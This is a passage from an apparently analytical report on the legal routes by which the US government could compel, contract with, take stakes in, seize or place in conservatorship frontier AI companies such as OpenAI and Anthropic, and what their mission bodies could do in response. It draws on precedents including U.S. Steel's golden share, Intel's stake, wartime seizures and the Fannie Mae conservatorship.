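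If Harrow decides to sue, its safest course is to comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order. Judges can sometimes do this within days, but Anthropic got its first injunction 17 days after it sued. If the military began using Harrow's model for targeting in the meantime, a later victory in court would not undo the damage.

Withdrawal works best before an order arrives. A company can decline a contract, retire a model or decide not to build one, and can then argue under the regulations that it may reject an order for something it does not supply. Amodei could offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier because the Pentagon had only threatened to use the Act. If Harrow deleted its model after receiving an order, prosecutors could call that willful refusal. Harrow's engineers could still resign, which might matter a great deal if the government wanted the company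 to train a new model.

A mission body would have little time to influence any of these choices. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days, and a trust that had to find, vet and elect new directors would probably miss a similar deadline. Anthropic's trust left a board seat empty for months in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation could act faster because most of its directors already sit on the company's board, but they would be reviewing their own decision. Its safety committee could quickly halt a release, though a valid order to release the model would override the halt. A mission body has most of its influence long before an order arrives, when it chooses the directors who will have to respond.

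Those directors would also risk criminal penalties if they refused, because the penalties apply to people as well as companies. Trustees who replaced directors specifically to defy a valid order might be prosecuted for conspiracy. Members of a mission body can lawfully choose directors who will challenge an order in court, but they should expect those directors to obey if the challenge fails.

### Bills that would create new powers

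By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three bills that would widen the government's power to give orders: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft (Transformer, "The strongest AI bills yet", December 2026). None has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

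These bills mainly concern powers to stop or slow AI development, whereas the Defense Production Act can compel a company to supply its products. The new powers would interfere less with mission bodies, because a regulator's permission to release a model is not an order to release it. OpenAI's safety committee could still halt a model that the regulator had approved. But a company that needed approval for every major release would have a strong reason to please the government in other ways. An official could delay a decision until the company accepted the Pentagon's terms for military use. Because the company would have agreed to those terms, the protections against an unlawful order would be much harder to use.

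## Contracts, security agreements and government shareholdings

A company can challenge an order in court, but it has few grounds for challenging terms it has signed. The board signs a control agreement for the company, so a mission body can block one directly only if the deal requires something the body controls, such as its written approval or its votes. Otherwise it has to rely on the directors it has chosen.

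### What a board can sign alone

Delaware boards can sign away much of their power without asking stockholders. In 2024 the state's legislature added section 122(18) to its corporation law, after a judge struck down a contract that gave the founder of the investment bank Moelis a veto over many of its board's decisions. The section lets a corporation promise a current or future stockholder not to take certain actions without that stockholder's consent. The corporation must receive something in return, and the promise can't contradict its certificate of incorporation.

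A government could buy one ordinary share in an AI company under a contract that also gives it a veto over specified decisions. The other stockholders would not vote on the contract, although they could still sue over a conflict of interest. A government in a hurry would avoid anything that needed a stockholder vote, such as amending the certificate of incorporation.

### "Any lawful use"

A procurement contract is the easiest control agreement to sign, because executives can often approve it under authority the board has already given them. A January 2026 memorandum required "any lawful use" language in the Pentagon's AI contracts within 180 days. It also called for "models free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. A developer's usage policy normally forbids some things that the law allows. Once the clause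 removes those limits, the military can use the model for anything legal, and its own lawyers are the first to judge what is legal, often in secret.

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic expired. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the Pentagon dropped its requirement and no law replaced it, the contract would seem to let the model direct autonomous weapons independently, despite the red line.

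OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examined this claim within days. The published wording only partly supports the claim. The contract cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directs the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so the disagreement may soon matter in practice.

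After criticism of the deal, OpenAI and the Pentagon added language on 2 March that bars the military from "intentionally" using the system to monitor Americans in the United States, including through personal data that the government buys from companies. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement. This limit is firmer than the one on weapons, although the meaning of "intentionally" could be disputed when data was collected for another purpose.

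OpenAI's technical control over its models may protect it more than the wording of its Pentagon contract does. The company runs the models in its own cloud, keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems and has security-cleared engineers working with the military, so it can detect and block some misuse without going to court. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. But standard federal contracts require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and OpenAI has not published enough of the agreement to show whether it contains that term.

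Google accepted looser terms in April. It agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to The Information's reporting, as summarized in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The Decoder quotes a clause that gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. The contract also says that the system "is not intended for" autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight, or for mass surveillance within the United States. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said this phrasing has no legal weight, because ignoring it would not breach the contract. According to Fortune (2026), Google DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal.

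By May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that some had signed contracts and others were still settling the details.

OpenAI, the only one of these companies known to have a mission body, kept more technical control than Google. This is weak evidence that mission bodies help, since the two companies differ in many other ways and nobody has shown that the OpenAI Foundation shaped the terms. None of these contracts needed a stockholder vote or, as far as is publicly known, a mission body's consent. The Pentagon gained the power to choose among lawful uses. The OpenAI Foundation kept all its formal powers and can still appoint directors who would refuse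 to renew the company's contract.

According to Crowell & Moring, NSPM-11 also directs agencies to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies whose conduct is repeatedly inconsistent with its policies. A mission body that repeatedly made its company reject uses might lose it all its national security work. But the Pentagon depends on its suppliers too. In October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that the Pentagon had won the immediate fight, but that it was still unclear whether it had found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models.

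### Proxy boards at foreign-owned defense companies

The US government already rearranges boards by agreement. A company needs a facility clearance to handle classified information, and agencies will not normally grant one if a foreign investor could influence the work. The investor can sell its stake, or it can sign an agreement that limits its power. The rules are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the restrictions increase with the investor's influence:

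| Foreign investor's position | Usual arrangement | Effect on the board |
|---|---|---|
| A minority stake without a right to a board seat | Board resolution | The directors formally exclude the investor from classified information |
| A minority stake with a right to a board seat | Security control agreement | At least one government-approved outside director joins |
| Control, with some involvement in the business | Special security agreement | Outside directors outnumber the owner's representatives |
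| Control, with almost no involvement | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Government-approved US citizens cast the owner's votes and serve as directors |

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps the profits and decides a few matters, such as whether to sell, merge or dissolve the company. The proxy holders, who must have had no earlier ties to the company or its owner, decide nearly everything else. The government approves the proxy holders, reviews compliance and can withdraw the company's clearance if dissatisfied, but it casts no votes. Both the company and the owner have to sign, and owners do so because they would otherwise lose the classified work.

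Foreign investors own parts of both OpenAI and Anthropic, but none controls either company, so agencies have little reason to demand a proxy board. A different clearance rule could sooner affect the bodies that oversee the companies' missions, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). A parent that controls a cleared company must normally either hold a clearance itself or formally exclude itself from classified information. An agency could treat the Foundation as a parent because it appoints OpenAI's whole board, and might reason similarly about the LTBT. If either body excluded itself, it would still choose directors but could not find out what classified work they had approved. There is no public record of how agencies have handled this at either company.

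A proxy agreement would also take more from a mission trust than from a foreign owner. Suppose the Pentagon offers the hypothetical Harrow AI a clearance if its trust hands the votes of its director-electing share to approved proxy holders. The trust would have to consent, because the votes belong to it, and its enforcer could sue the trustees for agreeing. A foreign owner that signs such an agreement keeps its dividends and its say over a merger. Harrow's trust would keep almost nothing, because it has no claim on profits and votes only on directors. The LTBT's Class T share has the same limits.

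### The national-laboratory model

At a contractor-run national laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, and a company or university employs the staff and manages the work. The Department of Energy uses this arrangement at 16 of its 17 national laboratories. The department sets each laboratory's program, pays the operator's costs plus a fee, and must approve the operator's choice of director.

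Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, shows how little power the operator ultimately has. The University of California ran the laboratory alone from 1943. After a series of security and financial problems, the Department of Energy opened the contract to competition, and in 2006 the laboratory passed to a company that the university had formed with Bechtel and other partners. Another consortium replaced that company in 2018. The laboratory and its research stayed in place both times, and most employees went to work for the new operator.

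An AI company could run a laboratory like this alongside its ordinary business. If the government built new data centers and hired the company to train models in them, the board could approve the contract alone. If the company transferred its existing models or data centers, it would need more than board approval. OpenAI would need the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, and either company would need a stockholder vote to sell substantially all of its assets.

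The government would then own the laboratory and, under most likely terms, either own the models made there or have broad rights to use them. The mission body would keep full power over the company, which could resign as operator or decline to bid again. But the department could hire a rival, which would take over the computers and probably most of the researchers. A promise such as Harrow's rule against automated targeting would bind the rival only if the department wrote it into the new contract.

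A smaller version of this arrangement already exists. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. A company is less able to monitor its model or switch it off when the model runs on a government computer than when it runs in the company's own cloud.

### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Golden shares became common when governments sold state companies in the 1980s and 1990s, particularly in Britain, according to the European Corporate Governance Institute's *State Control, Economic Sovereignty, and European Corporate Governance*. The U.S. government got its first golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel.

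The share pays no dividend and the government cannot transfer it. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* that it lets the government appoint and remove one independent director and block certain decisions. The accompanying security agreement creates a committee of three independent directors who report to both the board and the government, an idea also used in facility clearances.

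The June 2025 certificate of incorporation, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* quotes, required government consent to:

- amend the certificate, except as the security agreement provides
- change the company's name, or move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh
- reduce or delay the promised investments
- close, idle or sell most plants before 2035
- charge average spot prices more than 15% below a market index
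- cut employees' base salaries before 2030

The company needed the government's consent for a list of actions, and anything on the list that it did without consent would be "null and void". The list included amendments, so the company could not remove the veto without the government's permission.

The clause also lets Donald Trump or his designee give that consent while Trump is president. Under any other president, the power belongs to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won't have* (2025). The White House said the share went to "whoever the president is", but the filings contradict this. Trump's *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation* (November 2025) gave the vetoes to a Commerce Department under secretary and the board seat to a lawyer in the same department.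 As a government employee, that director is independent of Nippon Steel but hardly independent of the holder of the veto.

The administration used the share within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel said it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, which would have eliminated 800 jobs. The administration vetoed the closure and the company complied, according to *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*. A veto over closures lets a government make a company keep a plant open. Similarly, a government that could veto the withdrawal of an AI model could make an AI company keep the model available.

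The *Harvard Law Review* comment considers the share legally sound and favors it as more flexible than fixed restrictions, since the company can try to talk the government out of a veto. But the legal basis is narrow. The government obtained the share through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign acquisitions, and it needed the companies' consent. If an American AI company has no foreign buyer, the committee has no acquisition to approve. The committee might be able to review a large foreign investment, because since 2018 its authority has also covered some minority stakes in companies with critical technology.

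The government kept its other powers after U.S. Steel consented. The order that allowed the purchase, *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* (Trump, 2025), reserves the right to issue further orders to protect national security. If U.S. Steel had had a mission body, it could have kept its board seats, but its directors would have needed permission for everything on the list.

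### The stake in Intel

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is much larger but carries much less control. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), the Commerce Department agreed in August 2025 to pay out $8.87 billion from existing chip programs, and Intel agreed to issue up to 433 million shares, roughly a tenth of the company. Some of those shares stay in escrow until Intel receives the matching funds.

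Intel has since issued more stock. It had 5.02 billion shares in March 2026 (Intel, 2026) and sold another 242 million in August (Intel, *Current Report (Form 8-K)*, 2026). If the government has sold nothing and eventually receives every share it is due, its stake would be about 8.2% of the combined total. It also has warrants to buy 240 million more shares at $20 each, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business within five years.

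The US Commerce Department owns shares in Intel but has no seat on its board. It must vote for the board's nominees and recommendations, with a few exceptions. At a company where a mission body, such as a benefit trust, chooses the directors, a government stake on these terms would help that body, because the government would usually have to vote for what the directors proposed.

One exception is that the department may vote as it likes on any proposal to end or seriously damage the company's relationship with the government. If Harrow's board asked stockholders to approve a permanent ban on military work, a government with Intel's terms could vote against it.

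Intel might also be unable to hold the government to its voting pledge. The company warned investors that the department can change the agreement unilaterally to comply with future federal law. Congress could therefore pass a law releasing the shares from the pledge. Intel also warned that enforcing a contract against the government is uncertain, and that a court or Congress might later decide the whole deal was unauthorized.

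Intel's board approved the deal without a stockholder vote. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares also trade, generally requires a vote only if a company privately issues 20% or more of its stock at a discount. A mission body would have no say over a smaller stake unless the company's own documents gave it one.

### Proposed federal stakes in AI companies

On 5 June 2026 Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes in leading AI companies. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that White House officials had been discussing the idea with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to an investment fund, and American households might receive part of the returns. The fund could resemble the "Public Wealth Fund" that OpenAI proposed in an April policy paper.

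In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, put the stake's value at $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation. The talks were at an early stage and could extend to 5% stakes in other developers, and a deal might require an act of Congress. An anonymous source in Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) said Anthropic was not in talks about giving the government equity.

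Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Tech Times describes this as a 50% stake plus a 50% tax on the companies' stock, although the tax may be how the government would collect the shares. Unlike OpenAI's offer, the plan would not require the companies' consent. Trump said the two approaches were not "that far apart" on the economics.

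By early December there was no public sign that either proposal had become a signed agreement or a law. But the administration had shown that it would use the Intel method elsewhere. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to grant $2 billion to nine companies working on quantum computing, including IBM, in return for shares.

A 5% stake in ordinary stock would give the government little power over OpenAI or Anthropic. The OpenAI Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's directors, and Anthropic's founders would still hold 50.1% of the general vote. Both companies are public benefit corporations, which would help their boards defend a decision to give the government stock for free.

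A 50% stake would matter more, even if it left both mission bodies in place. At OpenAI, the government would need only a third of the remaining votes to remove directors, though the Foundation would still choose their replacements. At Anthropic, if the government received new Class A shares equal to half the enlarged company, it would hold at least 58% of that class and so would decide general votes whenever the founders deadlocked. These figures assume that each OpenAI share carries one vote and that Amazon and Google hold only nonvoting Anthropic stock.

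### A veto over releases at OpenAI and Anthropic

Suppose the Commerce Department offers each company a large supply of computing power in return for a golden share. The share pays no dividend and elects no directors, but the company needs the department's written consent before it releases a new frontier model. No AI company has issued a share like this, so this analysis relies on the known rules.

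| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Board vote | Five of nine directors, if all vote | Four of seven directors, if all vote; the trust elects four |
| Stockholder vote | None if the veto is in a contract; usually a majority if it requires amending the certificate | The same, but the founders' 50.1% can pass or defeat an ordinary amendment |
| Mission body's approval | Required if the deal changes the mission or governance guidelines, or singles out the Class N holder for harm in the certificate | No clear requirement, unless an amendment harms the Class T share's own rights |
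| Notice to the mission body | Its directors already know, because nine of them are the company's board | No clear requirement; the pre-listing certificate covered transfers of capable models and of most of the shares |
| Notice to a state | 21 days if the Foundation consents to a change of control or a material cut in Class N rights | None |
| Public disclosure | No general duty while OpenAI is unlisted | Normally within four business days, if the agreement is material |

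At OpenAI, five directors could agree to the veto by contract, and the Foundation might never need to vote. The Foundation could argue that the contract changed the company's governance guidelines and so needed its written approval. But nine directors sit on both boards, and they could approve the contract for the Foundation after signing it for the company, though Kolter and Christiano could object or sue.

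California has a stronger argument. The Foundation promised the state that the company's directors would consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Deciding who may stop a model release is almost certainly such an issue. The directors would have to explain how the veto served the mission, and could not justify it by the profit they expected from the computing power. If they could not, the attorney general could ask the San Francisco court to enforce the promise.

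A director's seat like the one at U.S. Steel would require a different procedure. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create most kinds of stock that vote on directors, and the Foundation would probably have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to share its appointment power. To avoid these steps, a well-advised agency would ask only for the veto.

Anthropic's trust has a better chance of stopping the deal at the board. If all four of its directors vote no, the agreement fails, but an empty seat would make that outcome uncertain. The trustees could also replace directors who favored the deal, if they heard about it in time. The founders could be bypassed too, because they elect only three directors and a contract doesn't need the stockholder votes they control.

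Once the veto was in force, OpenAI could release a model to the public only if both the Commerce Department and the company's Safety and Security Committee allowed it. Anthropic's directors could likewise decline to release a model, whatever the department wanted. A mission body worried mainly about dangerous releases might welcome the veto, although an official could withhold consent for political reasons or to press other demands.

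The conflict would arise if the share also required government consent before the company paused, withdrew or restricted a model. Unlike a veto over releases, a veto over pauses could have prevented Anthropic's November 2026 halt to general releases, just as the veto at U.S. Steel kept the Granite City plant open.

At OpenAI, giving the department a veto over pauses would conflict with the safety committee's power to halt releases. The Foundation would have to notify California's attorney general before any material change to that power, and the attorney general could sue to preserve it. No outside official has a similar right at Anthropic. The trust could replace all four of its directors, but the agreement would still bind the company, so the new directors could not lawfully withdraw a model without the department's consent.

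## Seizure, compulsory purchase and conservatorship

If a company refuses both an order and an agreement, a government can still take its property. The federal government has never taken over an AI company this way, so the evidence comes from takeovers of railroads, coal mines, steel mills and mortgage companies. Under current law, the president could perhaps seize some AI facilities after a company refused a military order. No conservatorship statute covers AI companies, and no general statute lets the government force stockholders to sell, but Congress could create either power.

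### The railroads in the First World War

In 1916 Congress let the president take over transportation systems in wartime. President Woodrow Wilson used this power to put the country's railroads under a Director General, Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, from noon on 28 December 1917.

The railroad companies' boards stayed in place but no longer had final authority over the trains. Wilson's proclamation, which the Supreme Court's *Northern Pac. Ry. Co. v. North Dakota* (1919) quotes, let directors continue their duties "until and except so far as" McAdoo ordered otherwise, and gave McAdoo's orders "paramount authority".

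The U.S. Congress (1918) settled the payments three months later in the Federal Control Act. The government could guarantee each railroad company up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917, and kept anything the company earned above that. It also had to return the property in about the same condition as it had found it. A company that rejected the terms could take its claim to the Court of Claims, and the president could pay it up to 90% of the estimated amount in the meantime. Companies needed the president's approval to pay more than their usual dividends. The payments totaled just over $1 billion, according to Financial History (2024).

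The railroad companies had become something like landlords, whose boards negotiated the rent and distributed it to stockholders. The courts treated the railroads as separate from the companies that owned them. In *Missouri Pacific R. Co. v. Ault* (1921), the Supreme Court held that a worker could sue the government, but not the company, for wages earned under federal control.

A similar law for AI would leave the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) with all their powers over companies that no longer ran their own models. Compensation might also be small, since a young developer that had lost money in most of the previous three years would get nothing under the basic railroad formula. However, the 1918 act let the president agree to a different sum where "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made the average plainly unfair, and an AI company would ask for that.

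North Dakota tried to stop William McAdoo, the federal director of the railroads, from charging more than the state allowed for journeys within its borders. The Federal Control Act of 1918 preserved the states' "lawful police regulations", but the Supreme Court held that federal control had displaced the state's power over rates. California's attorney general would probably lose for a similar reason if he tried to enforce OpenAI's safety promises against a federal operator acting under a valid statute.

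Wilson's power covered only transportation, so a president who wanted an AI company's data centers would need a different law.

### Seizing a plant after a refused order

Two statutes still let the president seize industrial facilities, but only after a company has refused or failed to fill an order. They are 50 U.S.C. § 3816 (*Utilization of industry*), which dates from 1948, and 10 U.S.C. § 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*).

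| | Title 50, section 3816 | Title 10, section 4882 |
|---|---|---|
| When the president can use it | In peace or war, if national security requires prompt delivery | In war, or when war is imminent |
| What he can order | Articles or materials that Congress has authorized agencies to buy exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program | Necessary products or materials that the company makes or could make |
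| What he can seize | "any plant, mine, or other facility" of the company | A plant that makes arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies", or that the company could readily convert to make them |
| Notice to Congress | 60 days for orders above $25 million | None |
| Payment for the plant | Fair and just rental | Fair and just rental |
| Penalty for refusing the order | Up to three years in prison, a fine of up to $50,000, or both | Up to three years in prison and a fine |

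Originally, either house of Congress could block the order by resolution during the 60 days. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that a single house cannot veto executive action, so that check is probably void, but the notice requirement may still apply. Another law, published on govinfo, covers factories that can build ships or war material for the Navy.

Congress wrote these laws for factories, and no court has applied them to a frontier AI model. The government could argue that a model on a hard drive is a product and that a data center is a facility. A developer would answer that a model is mostly a service, and neither statute mentions services. Section 3816 also applies only if Congress authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear program. A model on general sale fits that description badly, although a military version might fit it well. The wartime statute is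 broader, because "necessary supplies" could cover a great deal, but the government would have to show that a war was under way or imminent.

Suppose Harrow AI, the hypothetical company with a rule against automated targeting, refuses a valid order under section 3816 for a military version of its model. The president can seize Harrow's facilities, but Harrow rents its computers from a cloud provider that has not refused an order. If Harrow owns only offices and laptops, the government can seize only those. It would have to send the cloud provider a separate order, and that company might well comply. The same problem would arise with Anthropic, which relies on data centers belonging to Amazon and Google.

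Even a successful seizure would leave much of Harrow alone. The government could run the facility only to produce what it required. Harrow's trust would still elect the company's directors, who would control its other products and collect rent on the facility.

### Why the president needs a statute

The Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the main obstacle to a seizure without authority from Congress. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills a few hours before steelworkers were due to strike. The secretary told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States.

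Truman relied on no particular statute. His lawyers admitted that he had not met the conditions of the two seizure laws then available, the 1948 act and part of the Defense Production Act. They called the procedure under the second law "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. They argued that the president's constitutional powers, taken together, were enough to justify the seizure.

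The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Hugo Black wrote that seizing private property to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". Congress had considered allowing such seizures in 1947 and voted the idea down. Later courts have relied more on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who wrote that presidential power is weakest when it conflicts with the will of Congress.

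*Youngstown* would give an AI company a strong case against a president who seized its data centers simply by declaring an emergency. The case would be much weaker if the president had followed one of the surviving seizure statutes, because Justice Black also wrote that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use. The Defense Production Act no longer authorizes seizure, since Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

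The steel companies, which obeyed under protest, won quickly by the standards of the courts. A district judge ruled for them after three weeks, and the Supreme Court did so less than eight weeks after the seizure. But an appeals court suspended the district judge's order on the day he issued it, so the seizure remained in effect until the Supreme Court ruled. A steel mill changes little in eight weeks, but a government that held an AI company's computers for that long could copy its models, and a court could not be sure that it had returned every copy.

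An AI company facing seizure should ask for an immediate injunction, and *Youngstown* supports that request. The government had argued that the steel companies could wait and sue for money. The Court replied that the damage to a going business would be difficult or even impossible to measure, and it doubted that owners could always recover money for an unlawful seizure.

### What a temporary seizure pays

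In May 1943 the US government seized most of the country's coal mines to avert a strike. It made mine officials agree to act as its agents, had the American flag flown at every mine and put up signs reading "United States Property". Pewee Coal, one of the owners, sued for its operating losses over the five and a half months of federal control.

In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the Supreme Court agreed unanimously that the government's seizure of the mine was a taking, even though the mine's own managers had continued to run it day to day. The justices split five to four on compensation. Pewee had lost $36,128.96 and received $2,241.26, most of it for wage increases the government had ordered.

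Four of the five justices in the majority thought that a government running a business should bear the business's losses, just as it would keep the profits. The fifth, Justice Stanley Reed, would have made the government pay only for losses it had caused, so the case did not settle who bears the ordinary losses of a seized business. This matters for AI developers, which can spend far more than they earn while training a new model.

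The usual payment for a temporary taking is the reasonable value of the property's use, but Pewee hadn't asked for that. An AI company would probably ask for it and then have trouble proving the amount. Reed called the rental value of a working railroad over an uncertain period "an unknowable quantity". The rental value of a frontier developer would be even harder to estimate, because a few months might determine whether it kept its lead.

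In a seizure like the one in 1943, an AI company's chief executive would take instructions from an agency, while the directors kept their formal power to dismiss him. No court has decided what would happen if a trust's directors dismissed a chief executive for obeying the agency. A judge would probably stop them if the seizure was lawful, since they would be interfering with a federal operation.

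### Conservatorship at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Conservatorship removes that conflict by giving one agency all the relevant powers. In July 2008 Congress created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) to regulate Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two stockholder-owned companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The agency put both into conservatorship within two months.

The powers come from 12 U.S.C. § 4617, *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*. Once appointed, the FHFA immediately succeeds to "all rights, titles, powers, and privileges" of the company "and of any stockholder, officer, or director" with respect to the company and its assets. It can run the business and sell any asset without anyone's approval. No other federal or state agency can direct it.

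The grounds for appointing a conservator mostly concern financial trouble, but they also include hiding records from the agency and the consent of the company's board. Directors who consent in good faith are not liable to stockholders. The company has 30 days to ask a court to remove the conservator.

After that, the courts can do very little. In 2012 the FHFA agreed that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would pay nearly all their net worth to the Treasury every quarter. They paid about $200 billion over the next four years, at least $124 billion more than the previous terms would have required. Some of the companies' stockholders sued, and the Supreme Court decided their case in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021).

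The stockholders argued that a conservator should preserve a company, not strip its assets. The Supreme Court pointed to a clause that lets the FHFA act "in the best interests of the regulated entity or the Agency". The FHFA could therefore put the public's interests ahead of the companies'. Because the FHFA had acted within its powers, another clause barred the courts from interfering.

The stockholders kept their constitutional claim. The Justice Department (2020) had argued that their right to sue on the companies' behalf had passed to the FHFA along with their other rights, but the Court held that the transfer did not cover this claim, which any citizen with standing could bring. The Court then agreed with the stockholders that it was unconstitutional to let the president remove the FHFA's director only for cause, a ruling that made the conservator more answerable to the White House.

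A board has little security under conservatorship. In March 2025 the agency's new director, Bill Pulte, removed eight directors of Fannie Mae and six of Freddie Mac, according to securities filings described in National Mortgage News' *New FHFA chief revamps Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's boards*. He also made himself chairman of both boards, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FHFA director named chair of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac* (2025). Freddie Mac's chief executive, Diana Reid, lost her job the same week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

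In a letter published by Senator Reed's office (2025), a group of senators told Pulte that his actions "do not appear to be consistent with Federal law". But the boards had no independent power to resist him. More than 16 years after the conservatorships began, directors still served only as long as the agency wanted them.

### Could a conservator take over an AI company?

Current law does not allow the US government to place a frontier AI company in conservatorship. Section 4617 covers only Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the federal home loan banks. The U.S. Code's *Conservator; powers and duties* similarly gives a conservator all the powers of a company's shareholders, directors and officers, but only if the company is a bank. An AI company would not fall under either law merely because it was important to the economy or national security.

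If Congress copied section 4617 and replaced mortgage companies with AI developers, the new law would override the governance structures of both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, the agency would take over the votes of the trust's Class T share and the founders' Class F share. It would also take over the OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI's directors, because that power also belongs to a class of stock.

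The agreements with the states would not help much. The Foundation must notify California of a change of control only if it consents to the change, and a conservatorship could begin without its consent. A separate contract giving OpenAI's safety committee the power to halt releases might last longer, since the Foundation could claim that right as a party to the contract rather than as a stockholder. However, conservators can usually cancel contracts they consider burdensome, and a conservator who wanted to release a model would probably consider this one burdensome.

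The LTBT and the Foundation could still argue that the law itself was unconstitutional, as the stockholders did in *Collins*. They could not sue merely because the agency, as conservator, had abandoned a safety policy. If the law let the agency put the public's interests ahead of the company's, the agency might defend abandoning the policy in the language of the company's own mission.

### The price of a compulsory purchase

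A government that wants to keep an AI company permanently might force its owners to sell. Federal agencies can already condemn land and the buildings on it for authorized public uses, so they could acquire some data centers. Laws about land would be harder to apply to the chips and models. Congress would need to pass a new statute to take the company's shares.

The price would depend on a rule from the Supreme Court's *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910). The city had taken a small triangle of land for a street. The Chamber of Commerce owned the land, a bank held a mortgage on it, and a neighboring wharf company had the right to cross it and to keep it open for light and air. The land would have been worth $60,000 without the wharf company's rights, but the loss was only $5,000 with those rights in place.

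The three parties agreed to claim the full $60,000 and divide it. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes refused to let them. He reasoned that the Constitution protects each owner, not the land, so a court must ask "what has the owner lost, not what has the taker gained". In 1913 the Supreme Court applied the same rule to a taking by the federal government.

No court has valued shares like those held by the OpenAI Foundation or the LTBT, so the following application of the rule is tentative.

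OpenAI's March 2026 valuation was about $852 billion. If the Foundation owned 22.3% of the company, as Not For Private Gain estimated, its shares were worth about $190 billion. The Foundation could also claim compensation for its warrant to acquire more shares.

The Foundation might also seek payment for its power to appoint the board. Private buyers often pay extra for control, and every 1% of OpenAI's value that a court assigned to this power would add about $8.5 billion. But courts usually award market value, which excludes any special value the property has to its owner. The Foundation could not claim compensation for the danger that a government would use AI in ways contrary to its mission.

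After the sale, the Foundation would be one of the richest charities in the world but would have no say over OpenAI. California and Delaware could still make it spend the money on its charitable purpose. The Foundation might fund safety research or start a new laboratory, although OpenAI would keep its models and patents.

Anthropic's trust would do far worse on compensation. If the government took only the Class T share, which has no claim on profits, it could argue that the trust had lost no money. It would have some support from *Marion & Rye Valley Ry. Co. v. United States* (1926), in which the Supreme Court awarded a small railroad nothing, not even nominal damages, because federal control had taken nothing of value from it. The comparison is imperfect, since the government had never interfered with that railroad, whereas Anthropic's trust would lose its most important power.

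The trust could reply that anyone who wanted to control Anthropic would pay billions of dollars for the share. That comes close to valuing the share by what the taker gains. The argument would be stronger if the trust could lawfully sell the share to the highest bidder, because its loss would then include the market price. Anthropic has provided for the share to pass to someone outside the mission, so a court could not assume that a transfer was impossible. But the trust's purpose would probably prevent the trustees from auctioning control, so a court might conclude that the share had almost no market value.

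The difference between the two companies is easiest to see by comparing what a government could take:

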